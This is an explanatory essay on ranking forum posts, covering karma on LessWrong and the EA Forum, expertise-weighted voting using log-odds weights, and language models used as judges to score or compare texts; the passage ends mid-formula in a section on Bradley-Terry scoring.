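# Language models as raters of content and as a way to weight votes by expertise

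## Ranking by votes and ranking by judged quality

Any website with more writing than its visitors can read has to rank it somehow. Social media feeds mostly rank posts by engagement, such as clicks, reading time and replies. Scientific journals ask a few experts to review each paper. Discussion forums usually let readers vote and sort posts by the result. Two proposals would use language models, AI systems that read and write text, to help rank posts. In one, a model estimates how much each voter knows about a subject, so that informed votes count for more. In the other, a model reads the post and scores it directly.

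Both respond to complaints about voting that predate language models. People have argued over those complaints at length on two forums that share much of their software: LessWrong, which is about reasoning and artificial intelligence, and the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), which is about how to do the most good with limited money and time.

### How a karma ranking works

Readers on both forums vote posts and comments up or down. The running total is the post's karma, and users build up karma of their own from the votes on what they write. Some votes count for more than others. A normal vote takes one click; a reader who clicks and holds casts a strong vote. In the table that jimrandomh and other LessWrong contributors maintain, a normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth 1 point from a new account, 3 at 100 karma, 6 at 1,000, 10 at 25,000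 and 16 at 500,000. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page lists the same numbers. In symbols,

karma = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where each v is +1 or −1 and each w is a vote weight, the number that multiplies a vote before the forum adds the votes up.

The weights grow slowly, so a user who goes from 1,000 karma to 100,000 ends up with a strong vote only about twice as heavy. *Revisiting the karma system*, a complaint on the EA Forum, still argues that the spread is too wide. The user who posted it had fewer than a dozen top-level posts and a strong vote already worth 5 points. Users also earn weight by writing things that other users like on any subject, so someone with 25,000 karma from posts about AI casts a ten-point strong vote on a post about malaria nets.

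Comments have a second pair of buttons, for agreement and disagreement. The forums count these votes separately and leave them out of karma, so a reader can mark a comment as both worth reading and wrong.

Karma alone would leave the same old favourites on the front page forever, so the ranking discounts it with age. LessWrong took its rule from Hacker News, a news site for programmers. *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* gives it as karma / (age + b)^a, where the constants a and b set how fast a post sinks. For Hacker News itself, *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) has the actual exponents:

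score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Without penalties, a day-old post with 101 votes scores 39.8 / 352, or 0.11. A four-hour-old post with 11 votes scores 6.3 / 25.2, or 0.25, so it ranks higher. The older post would need about 270 votes to match the newer one's score.

LessWrong adjusts the ranking by topic, including a default boost for posts on rationality. It later gave logged-in readers a front page that takes half its posts from this list and half from a recommendation engine. *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* notes that the plain formula lets voters know almost exactly what their votes will do. The same post criticizes the formula for burying nearly everything older than a week or two, which leaves newcomers with recent posts that are unlikely to be what they most need to read.

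### What votes are said to mismeasure

The most common complaint is that karma rewards broad appeal. Nathan Young (2022), in *Improving Karma*, theorizes that this depends on who feels able to vote. Most readers are not experts in any given topic, so posts that a typical reader can follow and check, often posts about the community itself, collect many upvotes. Specific criticisms that are valuable but hard to verify collect few.

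Ranking posts by total votes tends to favor those that more people feel able to judge. Suppose 600 readers feel competent to judge a post about the forum's manners and one in ten upvotes it, while 30 feel competent to judge a post on vaccine pricing and half of them upvote it. With equal weights, the first post gets 60 points and the second gets 15, even though the second impressed a far larger share of the people who could assess it. Adding votes also hides disputes, because a post with 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes gets the same 20 points as a post with 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

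Ranking by popularity, as karma does, can be defended because an accessible post probably does more for a random visitor than a technical one. Young takes this defense seriously, but answers that the test should be what readers themselves look back on as valuable. That test seems right, but accepting it means granting that karma may work well enough for choosing what to read tonight.

*Improving on the Karma System*, a LessWrong proposal, argues that a reader who skims and votes on everything has far more influence than one who thinks each post through, because the skimmer casts more votes. LessWrong's developers ran into a similar problem with their recommendation engine. Early versions raised click rates 20–30% by serving the posts with the most clickbait-like titles. The developers had hoped that votes would correct for this, but readers voted on such posts at least as much as on others.

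Early votes may also influence later ones. In the experiment reported in *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly altered the starting ratings of comments on a news-aggregation site, so any later difference had to come from the alteration rather than the comments' quality. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. An artificial positive start made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Negative starts did not build on themselves, because other readers corrected them. The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

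It is less clear how far this applies to LessWrong. In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern flipped a coin for each of 17 new posts and used a second account to leave an early comment beginning "Upvoted" or "Downvoted", followed by a stock reason. After a month, the posts with the positive comment averaged 44 karma and the others 21. One post with 120 karma accounts for much of the gap; without it the averages are 33 and 21, and a standard rank test gives p = 0.20. The difference is in the expected direction, but the sample is too small to say more. A ranking with time decay should, if anything, increase the effect of early luck, since the first few votes also determine how many people see the post while it is new.

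The complaint about fame has the weakest support. Young predicted that a quickly written list of criticisms by a better-known author would do better than his own more developed post, but he granted in the same comment that the other author writes better and has a record of good observations. To separate the effect of fame from those advantages, someone would have to publish the same post under different names.

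### Karma against the Decade Review

To show that karma mismeasures quality, we need to compare it with a reference judgement, which is either a human rating or a later outcome. The usual way to compare two orderings is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

In the winter of 2021–22, the EA Forum asked users which posts from before 2021 had proved most valuable, and their answers provide a natural reference for judged quality. The announcement, *Effective Altruism: The First Decade*, says that karma shows how many people liked a post right away, not what the post went on to achieve. Users nominated posts, reviewed them, and then voted on a scale from −9 to +9, where 9 meant a timeless post that the community should build on for years. The more points a user gave out, the less each vote counted, so heavy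 voters all had about the same total influence.

Young compared the top 150 posts in the Review with the top 371 by karma, using karma adjusted for the Forum's smaller size in its early years. He assigned a karma rank of 1,000 to any Review post missing from the karma list. The correlation between the two sets of ranks was 0.47, which he called a passing grade.

Over half of the 150 posts were missing, so Young filled them in with a value he chose, and a different value would have given a different correlation. He acknowledges this and asks for better methods. The sample also leaves out posts that earned a lot of karma but finished outside the Review's top 150, which is where popular but shallow posts would turn up.

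The raw overlap may be more informative than the 0.47. The Forum had over 4,000 eligible posts, so a random list of 371 would include about 9% of the Review's favourites. The top 371 by karma included somewhat under half, which is far better than chance but still misses many. Some of those misses shouldn't count against karma, because the announcement invited users to crosspost good writing from elsewhere, and those posts had only weeks to gain karma before the vote. Young also doesn't mention removing posts from 2021 and 2022, which the Review excluded. If they stayed in, they took up places among the 371.

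Other features of the Review make the reference judgement depend partly on karma, which brings the two rankings closer together for reasons unrelated to quality. The announcement recommended that people start with a list of their own past upvotes. People could only vouch for posts they had read, and karma had influenced which posts they read. According to readers who opened the spreadsheet behind *Results from the First Decade Review*, the final score doubled the points from users with more than 1,000 karma before adding everyone else's.

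*What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* compares karma with a different reference, numerical estimates of each post's impact. It finds a correlation of about 0.4, but from only eight posts (p = 0.3). With so few posts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to nearly 0.9, so the similarity to Young's figure means little.

### The two proposals

*Improving on the Karma System* proposes an early version of both ideas, with people as the judges. Readers would rate each post from half a star to five stars using written guidelines, for instance one star each for clarity, interest, correctness, informativeness and friendliness. Moderators would carefully rate a small sample of posts. Users' ratings would then count for more if they were close to the moderators' and for less if they weren't, and a post's overall rating would be the weighted average.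 An average doesn't rise just because more people rate the post.

The bottleneck in such a scheme is the moderators' time. In 2022, Young scored the alternatives to karma and gave a machine-learning ranking zero out of ten for ease. Language models make such a scheme easier because they can take over either the rating of content or the weighting of votes by expertise.

With *model-estimated vote weights*, people still vote, but a model estimates each voter's expertise in each subject from evidence such as their past comments. The forum converts this estimate into the vote weight w in the karma sum. The weight therefore depends on the subject, unlike in the present tables or in *EigenKarma*, a system that trusts users according to the upvotes they get from other trusted users.

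With *model scores for content*, a judge model (a language model asked to score or compare texts) reads the post. It uses a rubric, which sets out the criteria and scale, to score the post separately for truth (are the claims correct?), significance (how much would it matter if they were?) and novelty (did people already know this?). No reader has to vote, but the forum must still decide whether and how to combine the three scores.

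Suppose a post reports a statistical error in a well-known trial of school meals. Two trial statisticians with new accounts vote it up. Three long-standing members who write about AI, each with a little over 1,000 karma, find it pedantic and vote it down. All five cast normal votes. A model gives the statisticians a weight of 4 on this subject and the other members a weight of 0.5.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
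|---|---|---|
| Karma | Five votes and each voter's karma | 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 = −4 |
| Model-estimated vote weights | Five votes, the subject, evidence of what each voter knows | 4 + 4 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +6.5 |
| Model scores for content | The text of the post and a rubric | Truth 8, significance 4, novelty 7 (out of 10) |

If the statisticians change their votes, the expertise-weighted total falls to −9.5 and the content scores stay the same. If the author edits the post and introduces a serious error, the content scores should drop, but the weighted total won't change until somebody votes again. The weighted total is unreliable when the model misjudges who understands statistics, or when nobody who does has voted. Content scores are unreliable when the model can't tell whether an alleged error is real, and the quality of a post like this one depends on that.

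### Reliability and validity

A score's reliability is easy to confuse with its validity. Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same text agree. Validity is how well a rating measures the quality it is meant to measure, which people estimate in practice by comparing the rating with a reference judgement.

Suppose a judge model scores five posts twice, and a panel of experts scores them once.

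| Post | Model, first run | Model, second run | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation, the most common kind, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's two ranks. The model's two runs put the posts in the same order, so every d is zero and ρ = 1. Against the experts the differences are 1, 3, 0, 3 and 1. Their squares add up to 20, and ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0. The model is as consistent as anyone could ask, and its ordering has nothing to do with the experts'. Perhaps it rewards length, and A happens to be the longest post and E the shortest. Running it a hundred more times would not reveal the problem.

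Noise in the reference judgement also limits the validity that a test can show. If two expert panels rate the same posts independently and their ratings correlate at only 0.5, even a judge that knew the true quality of every post would be expected to correlate with either panel at about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. A correlation of 0.6 with such a panel is therefore a good result for a model, but it would leave a good deal unexplained if the experts agreed almost perfectly.

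## Weighting votes by the voter's expertise

In the school-meals example, each statistician's vote counted 4 and every other member's vote counted 0.5. Those weights were arbitrary, but decision theorists have worked out exactly how much more an expert's vote should count when voters independently answer a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, such as whether the trial contains the alleged error.

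### The best weight for an independent voter

Let p be the chance that a voter answers such a question correctly. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, showed that a group is most likely to be right if each voter gets the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

and the side with more weight wins. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the same rule and trace it to a proof by Shapley from 1979.

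The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Suppose yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes, and a voter who is right 90% of the time votes yes. That vote is nine times as likely if the answer is yes (0.9) as if it is no (0.1), so it multiplies the odds on yes by nine. A no vote from the same person divides them by nine. When voters err independently, their factors multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

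log odds on yes = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

This is the karma formula again, with +1 and −1 for the votes. The group should say yes when the sum is above zero.

No other way of combining the same votes is more likely to give the right answer than log-odds weighting. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove this by pairing cases. For any set of votes, either the answer is yes and the yes voters are right, or the answer is no and the no voters are right. A voting rule can get only one of these two cases right, and log-odds weighting always picks the more likely one.

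With natural logarithms, the weights are:

| Chance of being right | Odds | Weight | How many 60% voters this voter outweighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | none |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 | none (ties with one) |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 | 3 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 5 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 11 |

A voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, which is more than the combined weight of five voters who are right 60% of the time (2.03) but less than that of six (2.43). If the expert votes yes and the five vote no, the expert has only a 54% chance of being right. Only the ratio between weights matters, so the weights of 4 and 0.5 in the school-meals example would suit statisticians who are right 83% of the time and other members who are right 55% of the time.

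With good weights, a group can be right more often than its best member. Shapley and Grofman consider five voters, two of them right 90% of the time and three right 60% of the time. One of the best voters alone is right 90.0% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and a weighted majority 92.7%. Under the weighted vote, the two strong voters decide whenever they agree, and otherwise the majority of the other three decides.

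In small groups, the best voting rule can change abruptly when one voter's accuracy changes. If three voters are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the third should decide alone, because that voter's weight of 0.85 is more than the other two weights combined. If the first voter improves to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, also by Nitzan and Paroush, sets out when a group should use a simple majority, a single expert or something in between.

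An expert adds more to the group's reliability than the number of people they can outvote suggests. Berend and Kontorovich show that the group's chance of error is at most exp(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p − ½) × w over all voters, p is a voter's chance of being right, and w is the weight of their vote. A 90% voter adds 0.88 to that sum and a 60% voter adds 0.04, so by this measure it takes about 22 of the weaker voters to replace one of the stronger.

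The sum starts at a different value when yes and no aren't equally likely before the vote. If only one in five alleged errors in published trials is real, for example, it starts at log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 instead of zero. A single yes vote then brings the sum above zero if the voter is right 90% of the time, but not if the voter is right 70% of the time.

The weight also changes when there are more than two possible answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), where the voters are language models, uses weights that work out to log((K − 1)p / (1 − p)) for K possible answers. On a question with five answers, a voter who is right 90% of the time only ties with two 60% voters who agree on a different answer, since two voters would rarely choose the same wrong answer by chance. That reasoning fails for popular misconceptions. Adding up the weights also fails if voters copy one another, because the sum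 then counts the same evidence several times.

### What a wrong estimate costs

These weights assume that p is known, but a forum would have to estimate it. Suppose a model estimates that an expert is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 70%. The correct weight, 0.85, would let the expert outvote only two voters who are each right 60% of the time. The mistaken weight, 2.20, lets the expert outvote five of them, even though an expert who disagrees with all five is right less than a quarter of the time.

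Some errors do much less harm. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, study a judge who sets the weights without ever learning the right answers. The judge, who is right with probability q, estimates each voter's competence from how often the two of them would agree:

estimated p = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

In one example, five voters are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. The best weights let the 90% voter decide every vote, so the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% under equal weights. A judge with q = 0.6 estimates the best voter's accuracy at 58% and the weakest voters' at 52%, which makes every weight far too small. But the weights keep their order and roughly their proportions, so the group is still right 89.8% of the time.

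*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) treats each real weight as the correct one plus a random error. It reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion, that such weights can make up for almost any mix of incompetent voters.

These results are no reassurance if a model mistakes confident prose for knowledge, because that error gives the most weight to the wrong people. If the judge in the five-voter example swapped the best weights of the 90% voter and one of the 60% voters, the group would be right only 60% of the time, far less often than with no weights.

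The possible gain from weighting is also limited. Abramowitz and Mattei cite simulations by Baharad and colleagues, who drew voters' competences from a truncated bell curve and found that the best weights did little better than equal ones. The difference depended on how much voters varied in competence, so weighting helps most on technical posts, where a few readers know far more than the rest.

### From a voter's comments to a vote weight

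To weight votes by expertise, a forum could have a language model label the post's subject, read what each voter has written before, and estimate how often that voter would be right about the subject. The forum would then convert each estimate into a weight and add up the weighted votes.

The label the model gives a post determines who counts as an expert on it. The school-meals post is about both nutrition and statistics. If the model labels it as nutrition, nutritionists' votes will get the most weight, and nutritionists may not notice a statistical mistake. It would be safer to label the point in dispute, or to give the post several labels and average each voter's weights across them.

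Many voters will have written little or nothing for the model to read. Berend and Kontorovich have a formula that shows what is at stake for them. A voter who has answered k out of m earlier questions correctly gets the weight

w = log((a + k) / (b + m − k))

where a and b express what the forum assumes about a stranger. If a = b = 1, a newcomer's weight is log 1 = 0 and the vote doesn't count. With a = 6 and b = 4, the newcomer starts out as a 60% voter with a weight of 0.41, and nine right answers out of ten raise that to 1.10. This is half the weight of someone known to be right 90% of the time, which seems a reasonable price for having seen only ten answers. A model's impression of someone's comments could supply a and b, but for a silent reader the forum has to choose them, and the choice amounts to a policy on newcomers.

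Grading people on their comments also raises a privacy problem, even when the comments are public. Publishing the grades exposes a judgement of each member's competence, but if the forum keeps them secret, nobody can correct a mistake. Unusual weights could also reveal who voted. If only one member has a weight of 3.7, a jump of 3.7 points in the total identifies them, though rounding would help.

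Some methods would use much more than comments. *ExPerT* (2026) infers expertise partly from how people type, and one system it compares against gives the model each user's age, gender, nationality and native language. A forum that copied the comparison system would let nationality influence the weight of a vote.

The estimate can be wrong because writing about a subject and being right about it are different skills. A science journalist may leave hundreds of clear comments on clinical trials, while a trial statistician leaves three short ones. The forum would also have to convert a label such as "expert" into a value of p. To do that, it would need questions with known answers, so that it could measure how often the people the model calls experts are right.

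The plain log-odds rule gives an infinite weight to someone who has been right three times out of three, because their observed p is 1. With a = b = 1, Berend and Kontorovich's formula gives them a weight of 1.39 instead.

Anyone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that such votes are still informative, since whatever a reliably mistaken person votes for is probably false. Abramowitz and Mattei reply, in effect, that people who learn that their weight is negative may start voting the other way. Negative weights would also be insulting on a forum, so a minimum weight of zero seems wise.

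An upvote can mean that the post is correct, that the reader enjoyed it, or that more people should see it. The most basic difficulty with weighting votes by expertise is that upvotes often don't answer a factual question. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no correct choice exists, we could define one as whatever an infinitely large electorate would choose by majority. By that definition, the experts are the people with the most typical tastes, which isn't what people want from expertise weighting. Votes cast with the separate agree and disagree buttons on comments come closer to answering a question with a right answer. A forum could weight those votes by expertise and leave karma unchanged.

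A claim's share of the weighted vote can also differ from the probability that the claim is true. According to *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), weighted votes in a large crowd are well calibrated only if the crowd is already very accurate. In an ordinary crowd, claims with 70% of the weighted vote may be true much more or much less than 70% of the time.

### How well models judge expertise from text

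The most direct test is *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026), which gave seven language models 27,188 Slack messages from 43 people in one organization, spanning seven and a half years. The models listed the technologies, methods and concepts that came up and judged whether each person knew each one, might know it, or had shown no sign of knowing it. Then 27 of the people rated their own knowledge of the same terms from 0 to 100 without seeing the models' estimates.

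The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was off by 21 points on average, and half its estimates were within 15 points. The two Claude models were off by 27 to 28 points and the three GPT models by about 33. The paper doesn't compare these errors with those from guessing the same number for everyone. If the self-ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, guessing 50 every time, with no information about the person, would give an average error of 25. The best model may therefore do only modestly better than that guess, and the worst models may do no better.

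The number of messages per person ranged from 3 to 10,819. Estimates tended to be poor for people with very few messages, but errors were about as large for heavy users as for moderate ones. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that much of the traffic was small talk and coordination, and that people know things they never mention at work. Forum comments contain more argument than office chat, so they may be better evidence of expertise. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

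The self-ratings are a weak reference judgement, because confident people rate themselves highly. In *RecQuest*, Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog (2025) had participants take a technical quiz as well as rate themselves. Participants chatted with a shopping assistant to find a bicycle, laptop, camera, pair of running shoes or smartwatch that fitted a short story. Novices tended to describe what they wanted to do, while experts named components and technical limits. Language models then had to classify each participant's knowledge as low, medium or high from the transcripts, which Kostric and colleagues call challenging.

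People's wording does seem to give some evidence of their expertise, but neither test measures how well a model can predict the accuracy of a voter's judgements, which is what weighting votes requires. Someone can know what a confidence interval is and still misjudge whether the one reported for a particular trial is wrong. The right test would compare a model's estimate for each voter with how often that voter's later judgements in the same subject proved correct.

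### Weights from tests, agreement and trust

Forums could get weights in other ways, some much older than language models. The simplest is to ask people. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) builds expertise scores for 222 participants in a city vote from survey answers about their political confidence and their contact with local politicians and residents. It describes the score as only a proxy. If the answers affected voting power on a forum, people would have a reason to exaggerate.

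Roger Cooke's method, which analysts use for technical risks, weights experts by a test instead of by how they describe their own expertise. Experts answer "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst already knows, by giving a range for each quantity. They get weight if the true values fall inside their ranges about as often as they predicted, and more if the ranges are narrow. *Modeling Expertise in Group Decisions* lists choosing seed questions as a practical problem in this field. It would be a serious problem for a forum, because good seed questions have to resemble the forum's real questions, which are interesting partly because nobody has settled them.

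*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) proposes weighting votes by scores on a test that the voters write themselves. Each voter submits multiple-choice questions on the issue, others review them for relevance, clarity, bias and accuracy, and everyone answers a random selection of questions they neither wrote nor reviewed. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses 1/(q − 1) points, where q is the number of options, so guessing gains nothing on average. On ten four-option questions, a voter with seven right and three wrong scores 7 − 3 × ⅓ = 6 points, or 0.6 of the maximum. The voter's weight is that fraction, a power of it, or a version of its log-odds, kept within fixed limits.

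Manfredi proves that weights which rise with competence increase the average signal in favour of the right answer whenever voters differ in competence. He doesn't prove that the group will always be right more often, because uneven weights can also add noise, but the group was right more often in his simulations. By his rough rule, a test needs about 40 questions to keep the distortion below 0.1 when the scores are squared, and a forum would need a separate test for every subject. His analysis assumes that nobody cheats.

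A forum could estimate raters' competence without test questions by measuring how often they agree. Dawid and Skene devised the standard method in 1979. It starts from the majority answer to each question, estimates how often each rater departs from it, recalculates the answers with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats until the results stop changing. This works well if raters' errors are independent. But if three readers have learned the same mistaken rule of thumb and a fourth, a statistician, knows better, the three will agree with each other wherever the rule matters, and the method will rate the statistician as the unreliable one.

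EigenKarma uses trust between people instead. When a reader upvotes someone, that person joins the reader's trust network, and some trust passes on to the people that person has upvoted. In a simple version, if a reader gives three quarters of their upvotes to Ana and Ana gives half of hers to Chen, Chen receives 3/8 of the reader's trust by that route, less a discount for distance. Adding up all the routes is the same kind of calculation as PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them.

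Every EigenKarma user sees different scores, and there is no forum-wide total. A million upvotes from fake accounts don't change the scores seen by a reader who trusts none of those accounts. But newcomers whom nobody trusts yet may struggle to find an audience. The design also leaks information, because someone could open a blank account, upvote one person, and see roughly whom that person trusts. Unless the forum keeps a separate network for each subject, trust that someone earned with posts about AI also carries over to discussions of malaria nets.

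The "surprisingly popular" method, from Drazen Prelec and colleagues, works without rating voters. Each person gives an answer and guesses how many others will give the same one, and the method picks the answer that turns out more popular than people predicted. Suppose 40% say that the school-meals trial contains an error, but the average prediction was 20%. The method's result would be that the trial contains an error. The idea is that people who understand a subtle error also know that most readers will miss it, while those who miss it don't expect anyone to see one. But a faction that is larger than people realize would produce the same pattern, whether or not it is right. Each voter would also have to give two answers instead of clicking once.

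### The missing trial

Searches for a trial in which a language model set the weights of real people's votes found none. The nearest evidence comes from simulated raters. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Judge*, had a language model play panels of five people with different ages, personalities and levels of expertise. Each simulated person scored a screenshot of a computer-generated interface from 1 to 5 on five qualities, read the others' scores and reasons, and could then revise. The final score was a weighted average with

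w ∝ 1 + 0.5e + 0.5r

where e is the person's expertise and r is how well they represent the interface's intended users, both from 0 to 1.

Across 7,000 screenshots, each rated by five real people, the panel's scores correlated with the human average at 0.922, compared with 0.716 when the same model gave a single score without a panel. Most of that gain did not come from the weighting. When Wu and colleagues removed both the discussion and the weighting, the correlation fell only to 0.891. They don't report the separate effect of each.

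Even a clean result would be hard to generalize to a forum. The simulated people's profiles stated their expertise, so no model had to infer it. The formula never lets one vote count more than twice as much as another. The reference judgement was also the average opinion of ordinary raters, a strange target for a method meant to correct average opinion.

A forum could run a first trial without changing what readers see. It could use a model to set voters' weights from comments they wrote before some date, recalculate the totals for posts published after that date, and check whether the weighted or original ranking better matches the views of specialists who haven't seen the karma. The forum would already have the votes, so it would mainly need the specialists' time.

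### Whether weighted votes entrench a group's views

Both forums already weight votes by karma, and their members have argued about it for years. The main objection is that a group that gives more power to people it likes will keep liking the same things. Howard (2025), in *Poll*, describes a loop on the EA Forum in which popular views earn karma, karma brings voting power, and people who hold those views use that power to reward one another. Dissenters lose visibility and may stop writing.

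Knight Lee, a commenter on Howard's post, gives an example of how the feedback loop could grow. Two factions of 67 and 33 people upvote only their own side, so the larger one starts with about twice as many upvotes per comment. If voting power rose in proportion to karma, its advantage would become fourfold, then eightfold, then sixteenfold. Voting power in the actual tables rises too slowly for anything this extreme to happen, but Lee thinks some of the feedback remains. He proposes basing voting power on the number of different people who have upvoted a user, minus the number who have downvoted them.

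Another commenter, Jason, is more worried about strong votes. Three downvotes of 9, 8 and 7 points outweigh nine ordinary upvotes of 2 points each, for a total of −6, so a quarter of the voters can push a comment below zero. He suggests that when the forum decides whether to hide something, at most a third of the votes on either side should count as strong. The downvotes would then be worth 9, 2 and 2, and the comment's total would be +5.

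In the LessWrong post *Weighted Voting Delenda Est* (Latin for "must be destroyed"), Czynski argues that visible scores that give extra weight to well-known users act as social proof. Even readers who privately doubt that those users are right will assume that everyone else believes them. Hiding the scores from oneself doesn't help, because everyone knows that others still see them.

Defenders of weighted voting mostly answer its critics from experience. Toby Tremlett, replying to Howard, says weighted votes help keep moderation manageable and that he usually agrees when a post's score falls below zero. Abraham Rowe argues that the system has run long enough for entrenchment to show, yet controversial posts still change minds. A LessWrong user replying to Czynski lists writers who arrived as unknowns and went on to shape the site. These replies are some evidence for the system, but they come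 from people who stayed. Bob Jacobs, who says the karma system largely drove him away from the EA Forum, points out that the people it puts off are missing from the discussion.

Another reply to Czynski comes closer to the deciding question, which is whether high-karma users judge posts better than others do. If they do, weighted voting can be beneficial even if social proof is harmful. Czynski offers no evidence that they judge worse. Another reader asked for examples of good posts by little-known writers that had strangely low scores, and nobody in the thread provided a list. Defenders of weighted voting haven't shown that high-karma users judge better, either. One EA Forum commenter points to the Reddit community for effective altruism, where votes are equal and the discussion is in his view not great, but admits that the community may simply attract less committed people.

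Some people on both sides would accept a compromise. Several who favour weighted votes would cap the weights or narrow their range. Michael Dickens, who shares Howard's objections, would mind less if voting power stopped growing at 1,000 karma.

If a language model sets the weights without ever seeing karma, popularity no longer feeds directly into voting power, which removes one link from the loop that Howard describes. But the model could introduce an orthodoxy of its own by treating agreement with the usual view of a subject as a sign of competence. Karma at least reflects the opinions of many people, whereas one model's prejudice would skew every voter's weight toward the same views. A forum could check for this by giving the model pairs of comments that argue equally well for opposite sides of a disputed question. If the writers on the unpopular side consistently get lower estimates,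 the weights are measuring conformity.

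## How a language model turns a text into a score

To score a forum post, a program sends the post and a rubric to a judge model, then looks for a number in the reply. Suppose the forum wants to score the post about the school-meals trial for significance. The rubric might describe a typical 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and the prompt also tells the model to finish with one number. The model writes a paragraph on how far the trial has influenced school policy and finishes with "Significance: 4", and the program stores the 4. If the program sends the same prompt four more times and gets 4, 5, 4 and 4, the average of all five scores is 4.2.

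Much of the research on this process uses the rubric of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. Its experts rate articles for originality, significance and rigour, on a scale from one star (recognized nationally) to four stars (world-leading). Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, gave models the experts' instructions almost word for word, changing the first sentence to tell the model that it was an academic expert. They included each article's title and abstract but left out the full text because it had made little difference in earlier tests. A forum shouldn't assume that a summary is enough, since judging an alleged statistical error may require a detail that the summary omits.

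The score can be hard to find in the model's reply. Thelwall (2025), in *Designing large language model prompts to extract scores from messy text*, collected 1,446 awkward replies to REF prompts, such as "The article scores 95" and "I grade this 4/5". His rule was to take the overall score if there was one, to average the three criteria if the reply scored all of them, and otherwise to record −1 for "missing". With a simple prompt, ChatGPT 4.1-mini followed the rule for 72.6% of the replies. For one reply that gave three stars overall and then 4 out of 5 on each criterion, the model returned 3.6 instead of 3.

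Thelwall chose these replies because they were difficult, so ordinary ones should cause far fewer errors. A forum could avoid most of these errors by requiring a fixed format. It would still have to drop missing scores before averaging, because adding a −1 for a missing score to four 3s lowers the average from 3 to 2.2.

### Scoring texts singly, in pairs or in batches

In pointwise scoring, the model reads one text on its own and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two texts. In batch scoring, it reads several texts together and gives each a number. For 100 posts, pointwise scoring takes 100 prompts, scoring in batches of five takes 20, and comparing every pair takes 4,950.

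Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tried all three formats on 232 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Pointwise scores and pairwise comparisons ranked the papers about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 against human reviewers, and batches were slightly lower at 0.39. The pairwise method used 1,160 comparisons, about 4% of the possible pairs.

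The formats differed much more in where the scores fell on the scale. Huang and Zhou counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 6 out of 10. Since 97% of the pointwise scores fell between 6 and 8, pointwise scoring rejected only 4% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. Pairwise comparison rejected 66% of them. But comparisons don't place papers on a scale, so Huang and Zhou stretched the results to give the worst paper 1 and the best 10, which forces the scores apart.

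They then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, setting a separate cutoff for each method so that it rejected the right share of papers. This time pointwise scoring made slightly better decisions than pairwise comparison while using about a quarter as many prompts, though neither method agreed closely with the reviewers.

Pointwise scoring seems like the sensible default for a forum that only wants to sort posts, since sorting needs no cutoff, but it can produce many ties. Of the 232 papers, 87 shared the top pointwise score. With that many ties, a forum with room for 20 posts on its front page couldn't choose them by score alone.

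### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each text a strength s, and the chance that the judge prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose a judge model compares each pair of three posts 15 times.

| Pair | Wins | Share won by the first post |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 10, B 5 | 2/3 |
| B and C | B 10, C 5 | 2/3 |
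| A and C | A 12, C 3 | 4/5 |

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly: 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 and 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would do as well. To find the strengths, a program can start with all of them at 1 and keep replacing each one with

new s_A = (A's wins) / (15/(s_A + s_B) + 15/(s_A + s_C))

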